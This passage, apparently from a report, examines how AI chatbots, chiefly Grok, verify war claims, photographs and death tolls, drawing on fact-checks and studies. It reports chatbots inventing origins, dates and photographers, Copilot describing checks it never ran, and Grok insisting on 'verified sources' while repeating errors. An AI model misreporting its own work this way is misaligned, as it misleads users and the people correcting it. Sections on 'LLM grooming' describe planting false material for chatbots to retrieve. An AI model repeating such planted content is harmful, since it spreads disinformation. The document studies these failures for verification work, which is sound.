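Grok's own posts would be easy to filter out, but screenshots and paraphrases of them would be much harder. A more general safeguard is to trace each claim to the earliest source that could have known it, and to count all the posts that depend on that source as one. AI-written notes make this safeguard more important. In late 2025, by CJR's count, eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes visible each day. A later Indicator headline, cited in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), put the share of notes written by eight bots at 50%. If a note-writing program and Grok search the same web in similar ways, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

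### When someone plants the evidence

People can also publish false material hoping that chatbots will retrieve it or developers will train models on it, a practice known as LLM grooming. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated false claims from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, in 33% of answers.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputed that account. Its researchers repeatedly put 13 questions based on Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok-2, collecting 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Almost all the citations came in response to narrow questions about details that no mainstream outlet had covered. The researchers therefore blamed data voids (topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing) more than deliberate manipulation.

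Later tests fit that explanation. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI chose topics with little mainstream coverage, and two models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven in ten answers. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), a report for the American public broadcaster NPR, used false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked them and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference between these results.

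The sources that appear in an answer also vary with the language of the question. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states appeared in 34.6% of the answers in Russian, 9.8% of those in English and 4.0% of those in Latvian. Some answers may have cited these sources in order to reject them. The sources did not become more common as the election approached, which points more to how the assistants normally search than to a campaign timed for the vote.

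The first hours after a strike resemble a temporary data void. No reliable source has yet written about a particular video, so whoever posts first supplies most of what a search can find, and a manipulator does not need a network of websites to plant a false account. The manipulator can also look like a respectable source. When researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini about a story that human meat was being sent to Ukrainian warehouses, it cited an article from r-FBI, an outlet under EU sanctions, as supporting evidence, according to Euronews (2026).

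### Ranking sources, waiting and linking

Sources are better ranked first by whether they address the exact claim, then by whether their author had independent access to the facts, and only then by how reliable the author usually is. Ranking by reputation alone, with agencies and fact-checkers at the top and anonymous posts at the bottom, would have prevented many of the errors above, but not the one about the collapsing buildings, where Grok relied on reputable outlets. In that case, a fact-check of the video or a displayed note about it would rank above a news report on the strike. Official statements belong in the answer with the speaker named. Posts are useful as leads, and a proposed note should count as no more than a post.

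Ranking outlets by reputation is also open to political objections. DeVerna and colleagues found that OpenAI's search models cited mostly highly rated outlets, but that the cited outlets leaned left overall, even when PolitiFact was excluded. A system that favours reliable outlets may therefore look partisan to conservative users, whether or not its verdicts are right.

GDI suggests that chatbots exclude a list of sites attributed to hostile states. This would stop some planted stories, at least until the people behind them moved to new web addresses. If applied strictly, it would also block statements that a chatbot needs to report what a government claims. In a war between Iran and the United States, a reader may reasonably want both governments' accounts, with a warning about who is speaking.

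Waiting for better evidence can greatly delay an answer. If Grok had waited until X displayed a note, the typical verification request would have gone unanswered for about another 15 hours, and most posts never get a displayed note. Grok's assessments may improve over time, but Indicator advises against trusting any single Grok verdict on fast-moving news or conflict imagery. The chatbot can answer immediately and leave out the part that no source yet supports, as it can with a post that makes several claims.

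Suppose that, an hour after the Minab strike, a user had asked Grok about a post claiming that the school footage was from Pakistan. If agencies had reported the strike but nobody had traced the video, Grok could have confirmed the reports, written that the footage's origin was still unverified, and given the time of its search. After Factnameh traced the footage, Grok could have called the post false and linked to the analysis. X could also send posts that attract many such requests to Community Notes contributors, as Bobek and colleagues propose, so that the missing evidence arrives sooner.

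Links let readers check whether a source supports the verdict, and most of Grok's replies lack them. But links can also make a verdict look better supported than it is, as the three in the Boston note did. Before adding a link, the chatbot should confirm that the page addresses the claim, and it should briefly state what the page establishes: "CNN reports strikes on Tel Aviv but does not mention this video." If it cites a site known for disinformation, it should plainly warn readers. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 30 did not use it to support the false claim, but about a third of those 30 presented it as one side of "conflicting reports". If the chatbot can't explain why a source is worth citing on the claim, it is better to leave the link out and say that it found no reliable evidence.

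## Checking photographs and videos

News reports seldom establish where a particular picture comes from, so pictures have to be checked separately. Requests to check them are probably more common than the 5% share in Wack and Warren's sample suggests. The sample contains posts with phrases such as "is this true" and "fact-check this" but not "is this real", which is a natural question to ask about a suspicious photograph.

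### One video in three countries

On 28 February 2026 the X account Globe Eye News posted a video of the aftermath of the strike on the school in Minab, and a user asked Grok for the exact time and place. Chandra (2026) collected the replies in *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM.

Grok first placed the video in Peshawar, Pakistan, after the Taliban attack on a school there on 16 December 2014. When another user asked for proof, Grok linked to an NBC News report from 2014, but the footage in it looked nothing like the video. After a user pointed this out, Grok replied that the two were identical, listed supposed matches ("damaged building, smoke, debris, silver car") and added that no strike on an Iranian school had taken place.

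Grok told other users that the video came from Kabul, where an attack on a school killed dozens of girls in May 2021. Later, it told others that the footage was from Minab and that it "matches 100% with today's event". Grok gave all three answers confidently within about a day. The last one was correct, but readers could not have known that from the wording.

The Kabul answer may have come from posts on X that called the footage recycled. According to RTÉ, the Catalan broadcaster 3Cat treated the answer as a case of Grok repeating misinformation from the platform.

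### How a reporter found the building

*Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (New Lines Magazine, 2026) is a reporter's first-person account that explains how to check such a video. The reporter began by looking for the earliest upload, running screenshots from several points in the video through Google, Bing and Yandex's reverse image search, which looks for copies of a picture. The searches found no copy older than 28 February. An older copy would have ruled the video out as evidence of the strike, because a video that was online in 2021 can't show a strike in 2026.

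The reporter then worked out the location. A source said the school stood beside a naval base on Resalat Boulevard, which narrowed the search to one road. The reporter spent about 30 minutes looking along it in Google Earth and OpenStreetMap for a building with the same outline and large trees in the same positions. Meanwhile, someone on Telegram posted a match based on the trees, the curb pattern and the structure, and the reporter used it to confirm the exact spot. Two other investigators, Chris Osieck and Anno Nemo, independently found the same coordinates.

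Matching a picture to maps and satellite images in this way is called geolocation. It depends more on how fixed features are arranged than on which features are present. Trees and curbs are common, but few places have the same trees at the same distances from a curb and a building of the same shape. A single feature that doesn't fit can rule a place out. That week, some accounts shared a picture of a missile launch that they said had taken place near the school. The picture showed snow-capped mountains, which aren't visible from Minab, and another researcher traced it to Zanjan, about 800 miles away.

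The satellite image has to be genuine too. The German broadcaster DW quotes a warning that people overestimate how hard such images are to fake, so an established map archive is a safer reference than one posted in the thread.

Geolocation shows where a video was filmed but not when. The reporter's only evidence for the date was that no older copies had turned up, which is weaker evidence because search engines miss many pictures. But the two findings support each other. Placing the building in Minab rules out Peshawar and Kabul, and if the video were old, it would have to show an earlier attack on the same school that nobody reported.

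These steps produce an older copy of the video, coordinates or a landmark, and the Grok replies that Chandra quotes include none of them. The model may have run searches that an outsider can't see. But it listed rubble, smoke and a crowd, which appear at almost any bombed building and so could hardly distinguish one attack from another. The NBC link came closest to a check, but it failed when someone opened it.

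### Real pictures called old or fake

Grok made the same error about photographs of the victims' freshly dug graves in Minab. It said the photographs showed Jakarta, and elsewhere it gave a different explanation, according to ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493* records that Gemini made a similar mistake, and that between them the two chatbots attributed one of the photographs to disasters in Turkey or Indonesia.

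In India, an opposition spokesperson shared the picture, and a lawyer with a large following told them it showed Indonesia during Covid. More than 600,000 people viewed the lawyer's post. There is no evidence that the lawyer got the claim from a chatbot. The fact-checking site Alt News ran a reverse image search and found the photograph in a post by Iran's foreign minister and on Reuters' website, with a caption dated 2 March 2026. Reuters had credited an Iranian government source, so the caption alone might not persuade a sceptic. Alt News therefore also used Google Maps to match photographs of the site to the cemetery in Minab.

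The best-known errors of this kind concern hunger in Gaza. On 26 July 2025 Abdel Kareem Hana of the Associated Press (AP) photographed a girl pleading for food in Gaza City. Grok told users that she was a Yazidi girl fleeing the Islamic State in Iraq in August 2014, and one reply credited the picture to Rodi Said, a Reuters photographer. *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* (Dirga, 2025) checked this for the Australian news agency AAP. Said did photograph Yazidi refugees in August 2014, but Dirga found no picture of his that matched. On 28 July, after users objected, Grok correctly credited Hana. The next day it again said the girl was Yazidi.

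Senator Bernie Sanders posted photographs of another malnourished child. *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot* (Atkinson, 2025) confirmed that Jehad Alshrafi had taken them in Gaza for AP that month. A user asked Grok only what year they were from. Grok answered that they were taken in Yemen in 2016, and users repeated this under the senator's post. DW's fact-check of Grok's claims about Gaza (2025) found many people using such answers to argue that the hunger was less severe than reported.

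A few days later, people accused Aymeric Caron, a left-wing French member of parliament, of spreading disinformation after Grok misidentified a genuine photograph he had posted, *Grok, is that Gaza?* reports (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025). Omar al-Qattaa of the French news agency AFP had photographed Mariam Dawwas, a severely underfed nine-year-old, in her mother's arms in Gaza City on 2 August. Grok identified her as Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen in 2018. A similar mistake about another of al-Qattaa's pictures led users to accuse the newspaper Libération of manipulation. When challenged about Mariam's photograph, Grok replied, "I base my answers on verified sources." It eventually admitted the error but repeated it the following day.

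A chatbot may keep a wrong answer even when users post better evidence in the thread. In March 2026, after Israeli strikes on Tehran, a real video showed fire running along the drainage channels of a boulevard. Grok attributed it to the Skirball Fire, a 2017 wildfire beside a Los Angeles freeway. Users posted footage of that fire for comparison and wrote notes on Grok's reply. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, told Grok to revise its answer in line with the Community Note. According to RTÉ, Grok replied that the clip still matched Los Angeles and mentioned "edited Persian signs". The signs were strong evidence for Tehran, but Grok dismissed them.

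### False pictures accepted

An AI-generated burial scene circulated alongside the real photographs from Minab. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, consulted the forensics researcher Siwei Lyu, whose analysis showed that the scene was synthetic. When the charity later tested chatbots, Grok and a Gemini model called a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral real. So the graves case doesn't show that Grok generally doubts pictures.

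Grok made both kinds of error about the Glasgow fire. It placed a video of the fire in Tel Aviv, and repeatedly told another user that a genuine photograph of the fire was AI-generated. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) describes how its staff correctly identified both, by matching the video to one that the BBC had also used and geolocating the photograph to a street near Glasgow Central Station.

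Grok had made similar mistakes in May 2025, during four days of fighting between India and Pakistan. It identified old footage of Khartoum airport in Sudan as a missile strike on Pakistan's Nur Khan air base, and said footage of a burning building in Nepal "likely" showed Pakistan's military response to Indian strikes. Both cases appear in Arab News' *How AI chatbot Grok sowed misinformation during India-Pakistan military conflict* (2025).

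A faked video from the same conflict showed the Pakistani military's chief spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two fighter jets. Hany Farid, a forensics expert at Berkeley, identified it as a deepfake. He found that the voice was AI-generated and out of sync with the lips, according to BOOM's *Operation Sindoor*. Grok answered, "There is no evidence suggesting it is AI-generated." As with the AI-generated airport video that DFRLab followed a month later, a real war made the fake plausible.

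### Why a model that can see still errs

A reverse image search reduces a picture to a digital fingerprint of its colours, shapes and textures, and looks for a match in an index. It returns pages that contain the picture, and those pages often give a date and a photographer. The chatbots that the Tow Center, a research centre at Columbia University, tested in 2025 mostly wrote a description of the picture and searched for those words instead, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025).

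Chatbots can confuse pictures that fit the same description. One ChatGPT model mistook a kitchen wrecked by an earthquake in Morocco for one shelled in Ukraine, because both had partly collapsed ceilings. "Emaciated child in a parent's arms" fits photographs from Yemen as well as Gaza. If newspapers printed an older picture many times, the model may also recognize it more readily than a day-old one.

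A model can also give one detail too much weight. Grok identified Spanish number plates in a photograph of the 2024 floods in Valencia, but it labelled the city as Venice because a shirt in the picture had the words "Venice Beach" on it. It once mistook the location of a video from Tehran for Italy because the video showed Iranian flags, which have the same three colours as Italy's.

A chatbot can name the wrong place because an image resembles others taken there, but resemblance doesn't explain the exact dates and names. The model probably adds those because it writes by predicting likely text, and news captions usually include a day, a town and a photographer. It can supply these details whether or not it has found them, and they make an invented origin look researched. When Full Fact asked ChatGPT about the Glasgow video, ChatGPT attributed it to an Israeli news outlet and gave a date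 in October 2024 and a street in Tel Aviv. In the Tow Center's test, Microsoft's Copilot went further and described checks that it hadn't run, including reading metadata from a screenshot that had none.

As with written claims, the wording of a question can steer the answer. One user asked Grok whether the picture of the girl in Gaza was "from 2014", and Grok said it was. Users also asked about an AI-generated video of missiles raining down. In English, Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel, but in Arabic it linked the video to Gaza. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, an American journalism school, told ASL19 that the model guesses what an image shows partly from the words of the question.

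Adam Berry, an AI researcher in Sydney, suggested to Dirga that Grok's instructions to assume that viewpoints in the media are biased may have contributed to the Gaza errors. That is possible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, also placed Mariam Dawwas in Yemen. Mistral had trained Le Chat partly on articles from AFP, which had published the photograph.

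Models are more useful for suggesting where a picture was taken. They can read blurred signs and compare plants and buildings with a huge number of examples. GIJN reports that Bellingcat ranked 24 models on its staff's holiday photographs, and Google's AI Mode did best. Dates are harder to identify than places. *NewsRECON* (Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on press photographs. Without outside evidence, the models gave the exact location for 16% to 33% of the pictures and the exact date for 3% or fewer. Adding related news articles improved both results, but the best result for dates was still below 5%. A model's guess at the place can therefore be a fair starting point, but a precise date needs a source.

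### What tests in 2026 found

Most of the cases above involve models that xAI and its rivals have since replaced. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EviScene*, tested newer ones on 1,527 images and asked whether the scene in each was factually supported, regardless of how someone had made the picture. Each model judged the images alone and then with tools for web search, reverse image search and close inspection. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which keeps a model from scoring well by always giving the commoner answer:

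balanced accuracy = (share of true images accepted + share of false images rejected) ÷ 2

They also counted how often the answer contained enough evidence for its verdict.

| Model | Balanced accuracy, image alone | Balanced accuracy, with tools | Enough evidence, image alone | Enough evidence, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 78.1% | 3.7% | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.6% | 81.6% | 9.1% | 42.9% |
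| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.6% | 62.4% | 5.6% | 32.7% |

The tools changed these models' verdicts only slightly but greatly improved the evidence behind them. About half of GPT-5.5's answers still fell short. With tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 95% of the false images but accepted only 30% of the true ones. Failing to accept a true image is the error that hurt Caron.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *WorldFact-Bench*. They paired each original picture with a copy in which they had changed one fact, and showed models the two separately. For example, an altered film poster might credit an actor who wasn't in the film. Without search, the best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, judged both pictures correctly in 32.2% of pairs. It accepted 95% of the originals but detected only 36% of the altered copies. Adding retrieval doubled the score of one model, Kimi K2.6, to 26.9%, but raised another's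 by barely a percentage point.

Neither study tested Grok, and both left out the caption. On X, a caption usually contains a claim to check, which could help or mislead a model.

Chatbots did worse on synthetic video. For *AI Fools Itself*, NewsGuard's Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) made 20 videos of false claims with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and removed the watermark. They asked each chatbot two questions about every video: "is this real" and "is this AI-generated". Counting refusals to answer as failures, Grok failed to identify the videos as synthetic in 95% of answers, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Gemini in 78%. The chatbots rarely warned that they couldn't detect AI-generated material. Grok did so most often, in 13% of tests. With the watermark in place, Grok still failed 30% of the time, and it once attributed a video to "Sora News", an outlet that doesn't exist.

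Full Fact (2026) tested chatbots on claims that its staff were about to debunk. Over five months it recorded 39 major errors by Grok 4, ChatGPT and three Gemini models, most of them about pictures. It didn't report how many questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and that the current website debunked the same claims, but by then a search could find Full Fact's articles. OpenAI fairly objected that the prompts contained links to posts instead of the image files, which affects what the test measures. Full Fact now also publishes repeat tests, beginning with *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*.

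### When to name a place or a date

The simplest safeguard is a rule that the chatbot names a place or date only after it has found a match. To call a picture old, it would have to find a copy from before the event, compare the two images and link to the older one. This rule would have stopped the Peshawar, Yazidi and Skirball answers, because no such copies existed.

The rule doesn't work in reverse, because failing to find an older copy doesn't prove that a picture is new, and failing to find any copy doesn't prove that it is fake. In the Tow Center's test, GPT-5 labeled a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza AI-generated because its search hadn't found the picture in the press. Tonglet and colleagues point out that reverse image searches often return nothing. A video uploaded an hour ago may have no other copy. A strict rule would leave many of the most urgent requests without a place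 or a date.

Provenance data, which records where a picture came from, can sometimes help. A news agency's archive usually records who took a photograph, where and when. OpenAI attaches a signed record of origin to Sora videos in an industry format called C2PA, according to TechNewsWorld. Google puts an invisible mark called SynthID in its own AI images, and PolitiFact advises readers to upload a doubtful picture to Gemini and ask about it. Gemini recognised Google's images in all five of NewsGuard's tests, even without the visible watermark. A positive result is strong evidence that a picture is AI-generated, but a negative one is only weak evidence that it is real, because the picture may come from another company's generator, and a screenshot loses the original's metadata.

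A chatbot can also pass on work that people have already done. On the day of the strike, a reporter posted the coordinates of the Minab school on X. A reply with those coordinates would have let anyone compare the video with a satellite image without trusting Grok's interpretation of the video. For pictures that nobody has checked yet, the chatbot could refer the request to human checkers, but the argument would probably continue while the user waited.

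If there is no match, no provenance data and no human check, the chatbot should decline to name an origin, but it can still be useful. Mahadevan recommends asking narrow questions about what is visible, such as what text or landmarks appear, and a chatbot could answer those even when the user has asked "is this real?" Under the Tehran video, it could have pointed out the Persian signs without dating the video.

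For most requests, a chatbot should search for copies first, then look for provenance data and published geolocations, and decline to give a verdict if all of these fail. If a search had found the photograph that Caron shared, Grok could have replied with something like "AFP published this picture. Omar al-Qattaa took it in Gaza City on 2 August 2025." If the search had failed, it could have replied, "I found no published copy, so I can't confirm where or when this was taken." Some people would still have called the photograph a fake, but they could not have quoted a verdict from Grok against him.

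## Reporting disputed numbers

A geolocated video can show that a missile hit a school, but not how many people died there. A chatbot that searches for the death toll will often find several figures, and most may come from people who counted honestly. A figure is contested when competent sources report different numbers because their access, methods or definitions differ.

Limited access to information affects death tolls most early on. Hengaw, a human rights organisation, reported in *Dozens of schoolgirls killed in missile strike near IRGC base in Minab* (2026) that internet disruptions kept outside groups from checking the official toll after the strike on the school. Tolls also depend on the counting method. A list of names gives a minimum because it leaves out everyone nobody has identified, while an estimate tries to include those people but has a margin of error. Tolls also differ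 in whether they include fighters, missing people, or indirect deaths from hunger or untreated illness. Similarly, counts of left-wing and right-wing violence vary depending on which attacks the counter treats as political.

Two death tolls can differ and both be right if the count is still rising, for example "51 dead" at noon and "108 dead" in the evening. To check whether a toll is contested, a chatbot can compare the figures for the same day, the same unit (students, children or people) and the same kinds of death, and see whether a gap remains.

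### The school in Minab

On the day of the strike, Globe Eye News posted the video that Grok placed in three countries, and wrote that 51 children had died and 60 students were wounded. Those numbers matched the ones given by the governor of Minab, according to Airwars (2026), a London non-profit that compiles casualty lists from public sources. State media had first reported 5 deaths, then 24, 40, 53, 65 and 85, and by evening officials were giving 108. The next day an Education Ministry spokesman gave 153, according to Nepal News' *Death toll rises to 153 in girls’ School strike in southern Iran* (2026). Minab's prosecutor first gave 148 and then, on the evening of 1 March, 165.

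All of these figures came from Iranian officials, and most of the differences were probably due to timing. A bigger problem was whether a figure counted only students or everyone killed. The prosecutor called the 165 dead "students", although he had put the school's enrolment at 170, which would mean that almost every pupil had died. Hengaw noticed this the same evening. The Education Ministry's spokesman put the enrolment at 264. The subtitle of Mohammadi's *The Children of Minab* (2026) refers to 167 dead students, but the publisher's introduction gives 168 dead, 110 of them students. A chatbot that took the total from one source and the word "students" from another could overstate the number of dead children by dozens.

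On 9 April the Anadolu news agency reported that the prosecutor had cut the death toll from 168 to 156: 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month fetus. Investigators needed DNA tests to identify many of the victims, so the early totals may have counted some people twice. Later that month state media published the same breakdown without the fetus, for a total of 155, the figure in Dawn's *Iran says Minab school strike death toll 155* (2026).

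Airwars includes names released by an official in its minimum only if it can match them to independent sources. Its record, last updated on 8 October 2026, gives at least 157 dead, all identified by name, including 123 children. An older minimum of 152 still appears further down the same page, where a search could easily pick it up. Both minimums are lower than RTÉ's "at least 160" and the 160 children and five staff members that ASL19 still gave months after the official revision.

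| Date | Figures available | A correct reply at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February, first hours | 51 students | "Iranian officials report 51 students killed. The toll is still rising, and no outside group has confirmed it." |
| 1 March | 148, 153, 165 | "Iranian officials have given tolls from 148 to 165. Outside groups can't check them yet." |
| Before 9 April | 168 people | "Iran's official toll is 168 people, children and adults together." |
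| From 9 April | 156 people | "Iran has cut its toll from 168 to 156, including 120 students." |
| From 8 October | 157 named people | "Airwars has identified 157 dead by name, 123 of them children. Iran's own count is 156." |

None of these replies calls the post about 51 children false. The post matched an official figure when it appeared but was out of date by the evening, and someone who asks about it in December needs to know both facts.

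Grok's answers didn't address the toll. In one reply that Chandra collected, Grok rejected the report of the strike itself because the news came "only from Iranian state media (with no independent verification possible)". That was a mostly accurate description of the toll on 1 March, and a good reason for attributing the figure with "Iranian officials say", but not for rejecting the report of the strike.

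### How Gaza's Health Ministry counts

Sources disagree about the death toll in Gaza even when they report it for the same date. The official count was 74,812 on 5 December 2026, according to *Gaza death toll surges to 74,812 since onset of Israeli aggression* (2026) by WAFA, the official Palestinian news agency.

*How many Palestinians has Israel's Gaza offensive killed?* (al-Mughrabi and Farge, 2025) describes how the Gaza health ministry's method of counting deaths has changed during the war. At first the ministry counted bodies that reached hospitals, most of them with a name and identity number. In May 2024 it included unidentified bodies, which made up nearly a third of the total. Since October 2024 it has counted only identified bodies. The count leaves out several thousand people thought to be under rubble and, as of October 2025, 460 deaths from malnutrition.

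By March 2025 the ministry had released seven lists of the dead, with names, ages, sexes and identity numbers, according to Gómez-Ugarte, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation*. The seventh covered the first year of the war and listed 40,716 people, some of whom the ministry had learned about through an online survey. ReliefWeb reports that the ministry aims for a conservative figure, based on deaths that medics or a judicial process have confirmed. It doesn't separate fighters from civilians, because it considers its staff unequipped to make that judgement.

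The ministry may confirm a death long after it happens. Its count rose by about 7,650 between 6 October 2025 and 5 December 2026. Over almost the same period, WAFA reported 1,739 people killed since the ceasefire and 859 bodies recovered. Most of the remaining 5,000 or so presumably died earlier, and the ministry confirmed their deaths late. A user who reads the latest increase as the number of people killed that month will be wrong.

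Deaths added later also change the totals for past dates. The UN reported 45,541 deaths in Gaza by the end of 2024. In *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) put the ministry's figure at about 49,090 for a period only five days longer. A chatbot therefore needs both the last day a toll covers and its publication date.

### Israel's objections and the replies

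Israeli officials object that Hamas runs Gaza's government and therefore controls the figures. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the figures manipulated, according to the Dhaka Tribune. Gaza's health ministry pays its staff partly through the Hamas-run government, but it also answers to the health ministry of the Palestinian Authority, a rival administration in the West Bank.

Checking the published names is a better test than arguing about who pays whom. Airwars compared its own lists with the official ones for thousands of people killed in the early weeks and found a match of at least 75%, according to the Cyprus Mail (2024). Its director added that the official lists had since become less accurate, though the core collection of names was still strong. The UN often cites the ministry's figures and considers them credible.

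Israel's position on the death toll is less uniform than the objection suggests. In January 2026, an official told Israeli reporters that around 70,000 Gazans had been killed, not including the missing (Camino Gonzalez, 2026, *Israel broadly accepts Gaza ministry death toll*). A military spokesman replied that the published figures "do not reflect official IDF data". Reporting only that Israel accepts or rejects the toll would therefore leave out one of these statements.

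### Estimating the deaths that no list contains

The ministry can count only the deaths it learns about. Capture-recapture is a way of estimating how many it misses. The name comes from ecology, where researchers catch, mark and release animals, then see how many in a second catch already carry a mark. With two lists of the dead, the formula is:

N = n<sub>1</sub> × n<sub>2</sub> ÷ m

Here n<sub>1</sub> and n<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of people on each list, m is the number on both, and N is the estimated total. Suppose a hospital list has 600 names, a list from online obituaries has 400, and 240 people are on both. Then 60% of the people with obituaries are on the hospital list. If the same is true of all the dead, the hospital's 600 names are 60% of the total:

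N = 600 × 400 ÷ 240 = 1,000

The two lists together contain 760 different people, so the method implies that another 240 died without appearing on either.

The result depends heavily on the overlap. The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. If people write obituaries from the hospital's list, the overlap might be 300, and the estimate falls to 800. The formula also assumes accurate matching. If different spellings hide 40 matches, the overlap drops to 200 and the estimate rises to 1,200. Both lists must cover the same place and period, and everyone who died needs a similar chance of being listed. A family killed together may leave nobody to report their deaths, which makes the estimate too low.

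Real lists rarely meet these conditions. In *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan*, for example, two of the three lists drew on social media. With a third list, researchers can fit models that allow for a link between two of the lists.

In a three-list analysis published in *The Lancet* in January 2025, Jamaluddine and colleagues estimated 64,260 deaths from traumatic injury in Gaza between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024 (95% confidence interval 55,298 to 78,525). The ministry had reported 37,877. Spagat and colleagues point out that two of the three lists came from the ministry, which limits the study's independence. They also note that the plausible models gave intervals ranging from 47,457 to 88,332. That whole range is well above the ministry's count.

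Many accounts of this study get the percentage wrong. The journal's press release, reproduced in Scimex's *Deaths from traumatic injury in Gaza ‘exceptionally high’ and under-reported*, calls the estimate 41% higher than the ministry's number. It is 70% higher. The 41% is the share of the estimated deaths that the ministry had missed:

(64,260 − 37,877) ÷ 64,260 ≈ 0.41

(64,260 − 37,877) ÷ 37,877 ≈ 0.70

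A chatbot that copied "41% higher" and applied it to the ministry's count would get about 53,400, nearly 11,000 too few.

### Asking households instead

Spagat and colleagues used a household survey instead of the ministry's lists. Around New Year 2025, interviewers visited 2,000 households in Gaza, asked who had lived together on 6 October 2023, and recorded what had happened to each person. They recorded 393 violent deaths among 9,729 people. After weighting the sample to match the population, the researchers estimated 75,200 violent deaths by 5 January 2025 (95% interval 63,600 to 86,800), or about 190 for each death recorded in the survey.

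The ministry's figure for the same period is about 35% below that estimate, close to the 41% shortfall in the *Lancet* study, which used very different methods. The ministry's breakdown of the dead is also close to the survey's, with women, children and people over 64 making up 54.0% of the ministry's count and 56.2% of the survey estimate.

The survey has weak points. The interviewers couldn't enter northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, so they relied on people displaced from those areas. They also couldn't interview households in which everyone had died. One team recorded 100 of the 393 deaths. Without its data, the estimate falls to 64,100, still far above the ministry's number.

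Gómez-Ugarte and colleagues estimated 78,318 deaths by the end of 2024. They took their assumptions about under-reporting from the *Lancet* study, so if that study is wrong, theirs is probably wrong in the same direction. A chatbot reply that cited all three estimates as independent would overstate the evidence.

The number of fighters among the dead is much less certain. In January 2025 the Israeli military estimated it at nearly 20,000, based on bodies on the battlefield, intercepted messages and intelligence about the people at its targets. Hamas called Israeli estimates exaggerated but gave none of its own. The survey suggests that 32,900 of the dead were men aged 18 to 64. If nearly all the fighters were in that group, the Israeli figure would mean that about three in five of those men were fighters. The survey can't show whether that share is right, because its interviewers classified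 deaths only by cause.

### Tolls that change with the language

A chatbot may give a different death toll when asked in another language. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, about particular airstrikes, using Hebrew and Arabic for the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and Turkish and Kurdish for the Turkish-Kurdish one. The estimates were 34% lower, give or take 11 points, in one language than in the other, according to Language Magazine. Tolls were lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. The Arabic answers about Gaza also mentioned killed children six times as often as the Hebrew ones, The Jerusalem Post reports.

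GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and a chatbot that searches before it answers should do better if it finds the same sources in both languages. It may not, since the AI assistants that answered questions about Latvia's election drew on very different sources in Russian and in Latvian. In March 2026 researchers at the ADL, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok on antisemitism and the war in Iran. The answers were consistently better in English than in Persian, according to Israel National News (2026). That test didn't measure death tolls, but it suggests that newer models still treat languages unequally. It would be sensible for a chatbot to search in the languages of both sides and to use the same source for a toll whatever language the user writes in.

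### One figure, a range, or a source and a date

A single figure is easy to read, and for Minab it now works well, since the best counts differ by at most two. For Gaza, readers can't tell from "74,812 people" what the number includes, and anyone in the thread can reply with a different one.

A range misleads when its ends come from different methods. "Between 49,000 and 87,000" joins a count of confirmed deaths to the top of a confidence interval, and readers may assume that the truth is in the middle. The survey's range of 63,600 to 86,800 doesn't have this problem because both ends come from one method. Mixing dates is just as misleading. The ministry's count for December 2026 is almost equal to the survey's estimate for January 2025, so someone who put the two side by side might conclude that they agree, even though they are nearly two years apart.

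Giving a figure's source and date lets readers check it and keeps the statement true when the toll rises. News agencies do this routinely. In June 2026, AP's *Palestinian death toll in Gaza tops 73,000* (2026) attributed the number to Gaza's Health Ministry in its first sentence. But the way a reply describes the source can make readers distrust the number. The New Arab's *Israel denies accepting Gaza health ministry death toll* (2026) notes that some Western media called the ministry "Hamas-run" for much of the war. The label is partly accurate, but on its own it can lead readers to suspect that the toll is too high, while the independent studies suggest that it is too low. A reply that uses the label should also say what those studies found.

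The remaining option is to state what each side accepts. This can narrow an argument, because people who agree on a rough death toll can move on to who the dead were. But it takes more words, and it lets each side, such as a government, keep any number "disputed" by refusing to accept it.

The best default is to report a disputed figure with its source and date. If independent evidence suggests that the figure is too high or too low, the reply should include that too.

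### When a weak number stands beside a strong one

False balance means giving two claims equal standing when the evidence for them is unequal. This can happen by accident with numbers, because figures look alike in a sentence regardless of how people arrived at them. After describing the *Lancet* study and Spagat's estimate, The New Arab reports that Francesca Albanese, a UN special rapporteur, said some scholars put Gaza's toll as high as 680,000, including indirect deaths, but it gives no method for that figure. A chatbot summarising the article could easily write that "estimates range from 75,000 to 680,000".

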